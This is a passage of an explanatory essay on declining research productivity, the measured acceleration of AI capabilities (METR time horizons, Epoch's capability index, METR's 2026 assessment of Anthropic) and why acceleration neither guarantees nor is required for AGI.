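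The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, or growth of about 35% a year with continuous compounding. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. If the research effort of the early 1970s counts as one unit, growth per unit fell from 35% a year to about 1.9%.

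The table combines figures from the 2017 version of the paper with some from a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

| Measure of progress | Rise in research effort | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, since the early 1970s | More than 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | 6-fold to 24-fold | About 5% |
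| Life expectancy | Almost 16-fold | About 5% |
| US TFP, since the 1930s | 23-fold | 5.1% |

Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual companies and found that research productivity had fallen in more than 85% of them.

For the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell 41-fold, mostly because research effort rose 23-fold. Research productivity would have fallen 23-fold even if TFP had kept growing at the same rate. TFP growth slowed by a factor of less than 2, which accounts for the rest of the decline. The 23-fold figure is rough because it includes spending on software, books, music and films.

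Technology can keep growing at a steady exponential rate while research productivity falls, as long as research effort rises fast enough to make up for it. In the growth equation from earlier sections, A′ = g·S·A^φ, where A is the level of technology and S is the number of researchers, research productivity is g·A^(φ−1). When φ is below 1, research productivity falls as technology improves. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while transistor density grew by 35% a year, so 1 − φ is about 6.8/35, or 0.19. Each doubling of density therefore made research about 13% less productive.

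If chip companies had stopped expanding their research, progress would have slowed gradually. On these figures, the growth rate would have taken about 15 years to halve, so that density doubled every four years instead of every two. The economy as a whole looks worse. If φ is about −2.1, the estimate from the previous section, each doubling of TFP cuts research productivity by almost nine-tenths.

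### Does this mean that ideas are harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues treat a given percentage improvement as the same amount of new ideas, however advanced the technology already is. Critics think this makes a decline too easy to find. Clancy gives the example of US corn, where yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year between 1980 and 2008 while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Because yields were getting higher, the growth rate fell from about 1.5% to 1% a year. Research productivity therefore fell by a third if measured by percentage growth, but didn't fall if measured in bushels.

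The difference is much greater for chips. A commenter on Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that 25 doublings make a chip about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling adds 32 million times as many transistors as the first one did, so needing 25 times as many researchers is hardly surprising.

This is partly a disagreement about words, and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That question is still useful because Moore's law and most forecasts of economic growth concern percentage growth. Their evidence shows that a fixed number of researchers would not have sustained exponential growth, but not that researchers now add less to technology in absolute terms.

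Another objection is that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology. Breeding faster horses may have become harder, but engineers invented the car. Bloom and colleagues answer that gains from new technologies should show up in broad measures like TFP and life expectancy, yet research productivity measured against these has fallen too. This is a good answer to the claim that new technologies have fully offset declining returns in old ones. But TFP can slow for reasons unrelated to research, as Vollrath's work suggests, so the broad figures may overstate the decline in research productivity.

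What happens next depends on the cause of the decline. Researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries. They may also need longer training to reach the frontier of their field, which would explain why inventors file their first patents at an older age and work in larger teams. Or too many people may be working on the same problems at once. If research output rises with the three-quarter power of effort, for example, multiplying effort by 18 multiplies output by only about 9. Crowding would then account for a factor of about 2 in the 18-fold fall in research productivity, and returning to the original number of researchers would make each about twice as productive.

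Institutions may also have become worse at supporting research. Clancy mentions several possible causes, including companies' retreat from basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and pressure on scientists to collect citations. People could reverse some of these changes, but not a slowdown that results from earlier researchers having already made the easier discoveries.

In his Nobel lecture, summarised by Conversable Economist, the economic historian Joel Mokyr disputes the idea that discoveries must run out. He argues that advances in science bring harder discoveries within reach. The laser, for example, became a tool for detecting gravitational waves, analysing proteins and surveying the ground from the air. Mokyr is right that a field can become productive again after a breakthrough elsewhere. But such advances occurred throughout the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, and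 research productivity, measured in percentages, still fell.

### Patents and the growth of firms

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) examined separately whether research still led to ideas, measured by patents, and whether ideas still led to growth. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records of private firms with employees, covering 1977 to 2021.

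The firms' spending on research and development (R&D) nearly tripled after adjusting for inflation, and patents per dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Earlier studies had found a decline partly because they used only publicly traded companies, which account for a shrinking share of US patents. Fort and colleagues found the same decline in patents per dollar among those companies.

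Patenting also became more responsive to R&D. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its R&D by 10% typically got about 2.5% more patents. By 2012–2016, it got about 4.6% more. Firms still faced diminishing returns, since their patents grew by less than 10%, but the returns were not diminishing faster than before.

The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. In 1977–1982, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The decline was in the growth not accounted for by patents or by firms' size and age, which rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its 1977–1982 level.

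Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may no longer spread as easily between firms. If large firms are better at keeping rivals from using their inventions, each firm may still profit from its own ideas while the economy as a whole gains less. They did not measure this spread directly, so it is only a possible explanation. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. If so, adding researchers would raise growth less than Bloom and colleagues' equation implies. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* makes the same point about AI systems that do research.

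Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Companies keep many inventions secret, and patents range from worthless to worth millions. Patent offices can also become more lenient, and companies may file patents mainly to block competitors. Fort and colleagues therefore also counted citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. Both measures ended the period higher relative to R&D than they began, though breakthroughs surged and then fell sharply in between.

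They also argue that if patents had become less valuable, their link with growth should have weakened. This is reasonable, but patents might help firms take sales from competitors. A patent that did only that would be just as closely linked to its owner's growth, although it added nothing to the economy's productivity. The results are correlations, and a firm with a popular new product might both file more patents and grow faster because of that product.

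The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Bloom and colleagues measured percentage growth per researcher, and Fort and colleagues measured patents per dollar. Both can be right if firms produce more patentable inventions than before but each one raises the economy's productivity by a smaller percentage.

Other recent evidence supports Bloom and colleagues more directly. In the International Productivity Monitor, Danial Lashkari and Jeremy Pearce find that R&D raised productivity in US manufacturing more strongly in earlier years than over the full period they study. Their study does not use patents, so it avoids the problems with them. But manufacturers' share of US patents has fallen from over 70% in the 1970s to about 30%, so manufacturing no longer represents American invention as a whole well.

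### Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk used citations to look for a change in the kind of work researchers produce. A disruptive work makes earlier research less relevant, so later authors cite it without citing the works it built on. If they cite both, the newer work has added to existing knowledge without replacing it.

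The measure, called the CD index, is:

CD = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and c is the number that cite only its references. If these numbers are 6, 2 and 2, the score is 0.4. Scores can range from −1 to 1. The study covered about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and average scores fell in both groups.

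Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, think errors in the data caused much of this fall. If a database wrongly lists a paper as having no references, it can't count later papers that cite those references, so b and c are both zero. The paper then gets the highest possible score once anyone cites it. If 20% of old records had this error but only 2% of recent ones, the average score could fall by almost 0.2 without any change in the research.

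Holst and colleagues found that many works with no references in the database had received the highest possible score, although most of the original documents did have references. A plotting mistake had left these works out of the published charts of scores, but they remained in the analysis. They also found that a simulation with random citations reproduced the decline as long as it kept the faulty records.

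Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), pointing out that their critics' own statistical model, which adjusts for works without references, still shows a significant decline. They also objected that 20% of the critics' sample was not research. The sample included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries and comments, which rarely have references.

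The reply makes it unlikely that data errors explain the whole decline, but it does not show that the original estimate of the decline's size was correct. With tens of millions of papers, even a tiny decline would be statistically significant. The reply describes the remaining decline as large, but its size depends on which records are included, and the two sides still disagree about that. Citation habits can also change for reasons unrelated to how original research is.

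A fall in average disruptiveness would not necessarily mean fewer breakthroughs. According to Science Media Centre Spain (2023), the original study found that the amount of disruptive work stayed about the same while its share of the total fell. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology. If the number of breakthroughs each year stays the same while the number of papers and patents grows, the average work becomes less disruptive and each breakthrough takes more research.

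## Is progress in AI itself accelerating?

By the measures that researchers use most, AI has improved faster since about 2024 than it did before. It is harder to tell how general the speed-up is, what caused it and whether it will last. The detailed record covers only a few years, and most of the tests involve programming or mathematics.

### How the two main measures work

Researchers usually test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress, because early models fail almost all the problems and later ones soon solve almost all of them. METR's time horizon avoids this by using the time people need for a task as a common measure of difficulty. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set has 66 small steps from software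 work, each taking a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

METR records how often a model succeeds at tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. A simple curve of this kind is:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. An employer could not rely on such a model for an hour's work. METR therefore also reads an 80% time horizon off the same curve, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains. In this example, that horizon would be 15 minutes.

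The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works out how hard a benchmark is from the results of AI models instead of from human working times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale without assuming anything about how fast models improve:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 0 and 3, and *a* is 1. A model with a capability of 0 scores 50% on the first and 5% on the second. A model with a capability of 4 scores 98% and 73%. The easy benchmark is almost useless for comparing this second model with a better one, but the hard benchmark can still separate them. The scores of models tested on both benchmarks show how far apart the two difficulties are.

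On the ECI, as on the logarithm of the time horizon, steady progress is a straight line and acceleration is an upward bend.

### Epoch's test of eight curves

Epoch AI looked for such bends in its April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* The study fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The simplest curve was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The other six allowed for one sudden change of slope or for gradual acceleration of various kinds, up to a hyperbola.

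Epoch compared the curves by hindcasting, the method Nagy and colleagues used to compare laws of falling costs. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions against later results, then added the next observation and repeated the process. The main score was the typical prediction error over the following six months.

The pair of lines forecast best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the old trend and then improved about two to three times as fast as ordinary models had. Several gradually accelerating curves forecast nearly as well. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it can't show whether the rate rose once and then held steady or is still rising.

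The acceleration only roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score became 90% faster in April 2024 and that growth in the time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, several months after the first of these dates. But few models set a new record in any one year, so the estimated date of a change could easily be wrong by that much.

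On the WeirdML index, a single straight line forecast best, which indicates no acceleration. Epoch suggests an explanation in how reasoning models are trained. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a reward when it succeeds. This is easiest when a computer can check the result, for example by running a program or comparing a number with the known answer. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of such tasks. Legal strategies and history essays are harder to check, and progress on that kind of work may have sped up less.

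WeirdML doesn't test this idea directly, because a computer can score its tasks too. But it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a moderate change in slope could have gone unnoticed. WeirdML mainly shows that a speed-up on some programming tasks need not extend even to other programming tasks.

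### METR's revision of January 2026

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using 228 tasks instead of 170. The new set has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, compared with 14 in the old one.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
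| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

For the period since 2023, this revision shortened the doubling time from about five and a half months to a little over four. It did not change the seven-month doubling time for 2019–2025, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. People sometimes say the revision cut the doubling time from seven months to four, but those figures cover different periods.

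METR's estimate of the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, with both the old and new tasks, which is evidence of acceleration. But the estimate also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised that of GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, so the trend between them became steeper even though neither model had changed. METR's margin of error for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days on the old tasks, which just includes the new estimate of 131.

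The longest horizons are the least certain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Its range for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 170 to 729 minutes. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. When a model can do almost everything in a test, researchers know that it is better than earlier models but not by how much. The apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore have been partly a statistical artefact. Harder tasks would help, but they are slow and expensive to produce. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described the capabilities METR tracks as increasingly hard to measure.

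### Could the trend be two S-curves?

*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, the February 2026 paper that fits an S-curve to METR's horizons, also proposes a more complicated model. It has one S-curve for the abilities base models gain from training on huge amounts of text, and another for the reasoning abilities developers add later. If reasoning ability starts to rise quickly as base ability levels off, their combined growth can look exponential.

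The invented figures below show how this could happen. Base ability has a ceiling of 8 and reasoning has a ceiling of 64.

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base ability | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Reasoning | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 23.3 | 44.5 | 57.7 |
| Total | 1.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 15.8 | 31.2 | 52.5 | 65.7 |
| Steady doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |

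A researcher at period 5 would see a total that had roughly doubled every period, with growth picking up after a slight lull. By period 7, the total is only half of what steady doubling would have given. The mechanism is the same as in Kurzweil's series of S-curves, but growth slows here because no third curve follows the second.

Results since February 2026 count against the paper's simpler model, the single S-curve. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models when the paper came out, had a horizon of about five hours. If that was near the curve's midpoint, the ceiling would be about ten hours, because an S-curve's midpoint is at half its ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. One uncertain estimate would not be enough to reject the curve, but other measures have also kept rising. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, its public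 models improved from 169.9 for Fable 5, released in June, to 179.4 for Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model from November scored 186.3.

The two-curve model is harder to test, because assuming a higher ceiling for reasoning would make it fit any growth so far. It is a good reason not to extend an exponential trend indefinitely, but the data don't show where the ceiling is or whether another improvement in method will arrive before models reach it.

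Even a temporary acceleration would have a lasting effect. *METR time horizons now 10x year* considers the possibility that reinforcement learning gave models a boost in 2024 and 2025 that would fade by 2027. Doubling every three and a half months for two years produces about seven doublings, compared with about three and a half on the old seven-month trend. Horizons would therefore remain roughly ten times as long as they would have been without the boost, even if growth returned to its old rate.

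### METR's study inside Anthropic

Released models don't fully reflect current progress, because AI companies use stronger models internally before releasing them. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied Anthropic's progress from the inside, with access to test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and interviews with researchers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's scores on its version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

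METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate of this share as about 80%. If progress is now twice as fast as before, that estimate implies it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI assistance.

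Anthropic's employees believe that AI helps them much more than this. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast. If AI makes half the work on a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 54% as long, so it proceeds only about 1.8 times as fast.

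Outsiders can't fully check METR's explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own staff disagreed about parts of the evidence. The finding that scores have risen faster is better supported than the explanation, because METR published a chart of the scores.

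*nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes a different cause, large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models went through a similar change in late 2025. Nobody credits AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, since the AI agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's speed-up may therefore also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which it adopted a year after OpenAI. If so, each company sped up once, and the industry's frontier did not speed up twice.

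This is a serious alternative, and METR itself thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Both explanations could be true if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI assistance has helped sustain it. The public scores don't show how much each contributed, though the redacted evidence might.

Some of the acceleration may have been a single jump. Anthropic introduced a new line of models, Mythos, in spring 2026. Its price was about five times higher, and *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) suggested this might mean that the model was about five times as large. A company can't repeat such an increase every few months. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well. That growth is still a clear acceleration, but it leaves less for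 AI assistance to explain.

The ratio also depends on the period METR used for comparison. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more normal rate were a fifth higher, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But METR might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates rose again in the most recent data and models' usefulness has sometimes grown faster than their scores.

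### Do faster-rising scores mean faster-rising ability?

The problem of scale that Lewis raised applies to METR's ratio of 1.9. Each ECI point has a consistent meaning in terms of the odds of success on a benchmark, but a different convention would give a different ratio. The case for acceleration is stronger because growth in the time horizon, which is measured in a completely different unit, also sped up in 2024. But both measures depend heavily on programming tasks, so they are not independent evidence of a general speed-up.

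Scores can also rise faster than ability at ordinary work if developers concentrate training on the kinds of problem that appear in benchmarks, even if no test question leaks into the training data. Benchmark tasks tend to be self-contained and have clear goals, whereas real projects often depend on unwritten knowledge and on other people.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside AI companies show models to be far less capable than the charts suggest, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides such figures, reporting how often AI agents completed real research tasks at the company without help.

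| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, although METR had estimated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The two results come from different companies' models and different tasks, but the difference is large enough to support Naam's point about the level of ability.

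The evidence on growth is more mixed. Fitting the curve from the start of this section to OpenAI's figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, close to METR's trend since 2023. The 80% horizon, however, rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16, because success in October declines less steeply as tasks get longer. This calculation uses only two data points for each date, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But it is consistent with Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart. The length of task that AI can sometimes complete may therefore be growing much faster than the length it can complete reliably enough for people to delegate.

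Results also vary widely between kinds of research work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The average success rate can therefore rise or fall when researchers give agents different work, even if the agents haven't changed.

### Algorithms, computing power and pretraining loss

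Some researchers avoid benchmarks by measuring pretraining loss instead. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that this measure is likely to stay informative even as one benchmark after another becomes too easy for models.

By this measure, OpenAI's progress has accelerated. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that its pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI's scores on the ECI have not accelerated nearly as much.

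In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers another, fairly ordinary explanation for the sudden change, arguing that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied the accumulated research all at once. This is compatible with the company's own account. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI credits mainly long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly automation.

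In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The comparison shows how poorly loss can track what finished models can do.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
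| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points because loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but the second-lowest score.

Kaplan also revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, while outsiders had usually assumed more. He concludes that better algorithms have contributed more than bigger training runs to recent growth in capability. This supports METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

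Suppose a company triples its training compute in a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a sixth. The combined effect is the same as using 18 times as much compute with the old algorithms. Measured in doublings, algorithms account for about 62% of the gain. If training compute stayed the same, algorithms would account for the whole gain.

The sixfold figure in this example comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an article about the paper of the same name, which estimates that models need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites earlier research that found a threefold yearly improvement between 2012 and 2023, and estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold yearly improvement for 2023–2025. The later range is much higher partly because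 it measures how little compute a developer needs to match an existing capability, and includes improvements made after pretraining. The difference between threefold and 60-fold therefore does not measure acceleration.

But algorithmic progress depends on computing power. Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, as well as the final training run. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They observe that compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and derive that time horizons must grow in proportion to the growth of compute. If compute grew half as fast, a seven-month doubling time would become fourteen months.

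Under their model, AI research could not keep accelerating through better software alone. Anthropic's recent acceleration is some evidence against applying the model unchanged to 2026, because capability grew faster there without faster growth in training compute. This evidence is not decisive, because Anthropic may have increased the compute it uses for experiments, and any figures on that are not public.

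## Why does the answer not settle whether AGI is reachable?

The evidence on acceleration is mixed, so a reader who thinks AGI depends on acceleration might conclude that nobody can yet say whether AGI is reachable.

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays, Eden, Moor and colleagues describe the reasoning that links the two questions, which they call the Argument from Acceleration. The premises are that technological progress has long been accelerating, that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades, and that if it does, technology will radically transform people's bodies, minds, societies and economies. The conclusion is that such a transformation is likely.

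Critics mostly attack the prediction that acceleration will continue. If they are right, the argument from acceleration fails, but AGI could still be reachable for other reasons. Similarly, learning that a falling barometer is broken removes one reason to expect rain, but it may still rain.

### Writers who do not rely on acceleration

Several well-known advocates of taking advanced AI seriously say they don't need the Argument from Acceleration. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, begins with the history of economic growth, including Hanson's eras, but puts little weight on it. He writes that the case for a possible revolution in machine intelligence "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises or extrapolations from past economic growth". He also notes that since the 1940s, people have often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date has receded by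 about a year every year. He thinks the failed forecasts show that the problem was harder than the pioneers thought, not that it is impossible.

In Eden and colleagues' collection, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that an intelligence explosion is likely. They do not assume that Moore's law will continue, that technological trends are exponential, or that progress in AI will speed up instead of slowing down. In the same book, Yudkowsky, who also expects an intelligence explosion, writes that exponential theories of progress are probably wrong and that Moore's law has already broken down.

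*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an "intelligence fizzle", a scenario in which people build human-level AI and nothing speeds up before or afterwards. Engineers can build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but returns to further effort are only logarithmic. If the AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself, it gains about 6.91 units. Reinvesting that gain raises the figure to about 6.915, after which it hardly changes. Moore's law ends, most skilled human workers remain cheaper than AI, and life goes on much as before for centuries. The scenario coherently describes a world that reaches AGI without acceleration, though Yudkowsky doesn't predict it.

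Sceptics about Kurzweil's curves can also accept that advanced AI is possible. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects Kurzweil's picture of steady progress towards 2045. He still thinks people might build superintelligent AI within a century, though he considers this less likely than many technology enthusiasts do.

The writer Sam Harris made the boldest version of the claim in a TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it* (2016). According to Digitalcast's transcript, Harris said AI doesn't have to improve quickly, since "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". This goes too far, because progress can continue forever and still fall short, as a simple calculation shows.

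### Why AGI does not require acceleration

Suppose AGI needs 100 more units of progress and researchers now make 2 units a year. These units are imaginary, since nobody knows how to measure the distance to AGI. The table compares five paths in which any change in the rate is continuous. In the formula, t is the number of years from now.

| Yearly progress | Total after 10 years | Total after 50 years | Time to reach 100 | Upper limit |
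|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 5% a year | 26 | 447 | 25 years | None |
| Stays at 2 | 20 | 100 | 50 years | None |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 19 | 79 | 69 years | 200 |
| Equals 2/(1 + 0.05t) | 16.2 | 50 | 224 years | None |
| Shrinks by 5% a year | 15.7 | 37 | Never | 40 |

Progress accelerates on only one of these paths, but four of them reach AGI. A path reaches AGI if its total progress ever passes 100. On the path that takes 224 years, the yearly rate falls by about 92% before AGI arrives and keeps falling towards zero afterwards, but total progress still grows without limit. On the last path, people also make some progress every year, as Harris requires, but they never get halfway to AGI.

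The two slowest paths are hard to tell apart at first because in both, yearly progress starts at 2 and initially falls by 5% a year. After a decade, their totals differ by only about 3%, much less than the error in any real measure of technology. A forecaster could therefore be certain that progress was slowing and still not know whether AGI was two centuries away or unreachable.

Small differences in the rate of slowdown can also determine whether researchers reach AGI. If yearly progress shrinks by a constant percentage, total progress approaches 2 divided by that percentage. At 1.9% a year, the limit is about 105 units, so researchers reach AGI after about 158 years, but at 2% the limit is exactly 100, so they get ever closer and never reach it. Historical data on technology are far too rough to distinguish a 1.9% slowdown from a 2% one, and the distance of 100 units is itself a guess.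 If AGI needed only 30 units, researchers would get there in about 28 years even if yearly progress shrank by 5% a year.

Most of the evidence for a slowdown since the 1970s supports the claim that growth is slowing, but not that it will stop. If total factor productivity rises by equal amounts each year, as Philippon finds, its percentage growth rate falls indefinitely, and an economist would reasonably say technology is slowing down. But equal yearly gains correspond to the second path in the table, which passes every finite threshold.

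Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles at a steady rate, progress accelerates when measured in hours but not when measured in doublings. It even slows down on an artificial scale that takes the logarithm of the number of doublings. The choice of scale doesn't change which tasks the systems can do, which is another reason to treat acceleration and the reachability of AGI as separate questions.

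### Why past acceleration does not guarantee AGI

Technological change may stop accelerating, just as ordinary airliners stopped getting faster. Nobody could have predicted this from the airliners' speeds alone, because the cause was the cost of flying faster than sound.

Acceleration may also be happening in technologies that have little to do with AGI. Technology could improve ever faster on average because of cheaper solar panels and DNA sequencing, even if AI research made no progress. Most writers who claim a general acceleration give computing a large role, which makes their evidence more relevant to AI. But cheaper computation helps with AGI only if researchers know how to use it.

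A third possibility is that an obstacle may remain that more progress of the same kind cannot remove in any useful length of time. Bostrom gives an example from the early years of AI, when programs tried to prove theorems by searching through every possible sequence of steps. With five axioms and one rule of inference, there are 3,125 possible five-line proofs, which a computer can easily check, but about 9 × 10³⁴ possible 50-line proofs, too many for even the fastest supercomputer.

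Faster computers hardly help with this kind of search. Each extra line multiplies the number of possibilities by five, so if computing power doubles every two years, the longest proof that a program can find grows by one line about every 4.6 years. A program that starts with five-line proofs would need about 209 years of Moore's law, or about 3 × 10³¹ times as much computing power, to reach 50 lines. Researchers made progress by writing algorithms that use the structure of a problem to avoid most of the search, and nobody could have predicted from chip prices when they would find those algorithms.

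The Argument from Acceleration is partly correct, because if progress in the relevant quantity accelerates forever, it must eventually pass any finite threshold. In the search example, even the crude method would reach 50 lines if computing power kept doubling for long enough. But steady progress would also pass the threshold eventually, so acceleration only makes this happen sooner. The guarantee also assumes that the growth never ends and that AGI lies at some finite point on the scale in question, and historical data cannot establish either assumption. For example, a chess program's rating could rise forever without the program learning to do anything except play chess.

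### Allen, Greaves and the "complexity brake"

The best-known argument about such obstacles took place in *Technology Review* in October 2011. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in about 2045 with *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They allowed that one "might one day occur", but thought it was a very long way off.

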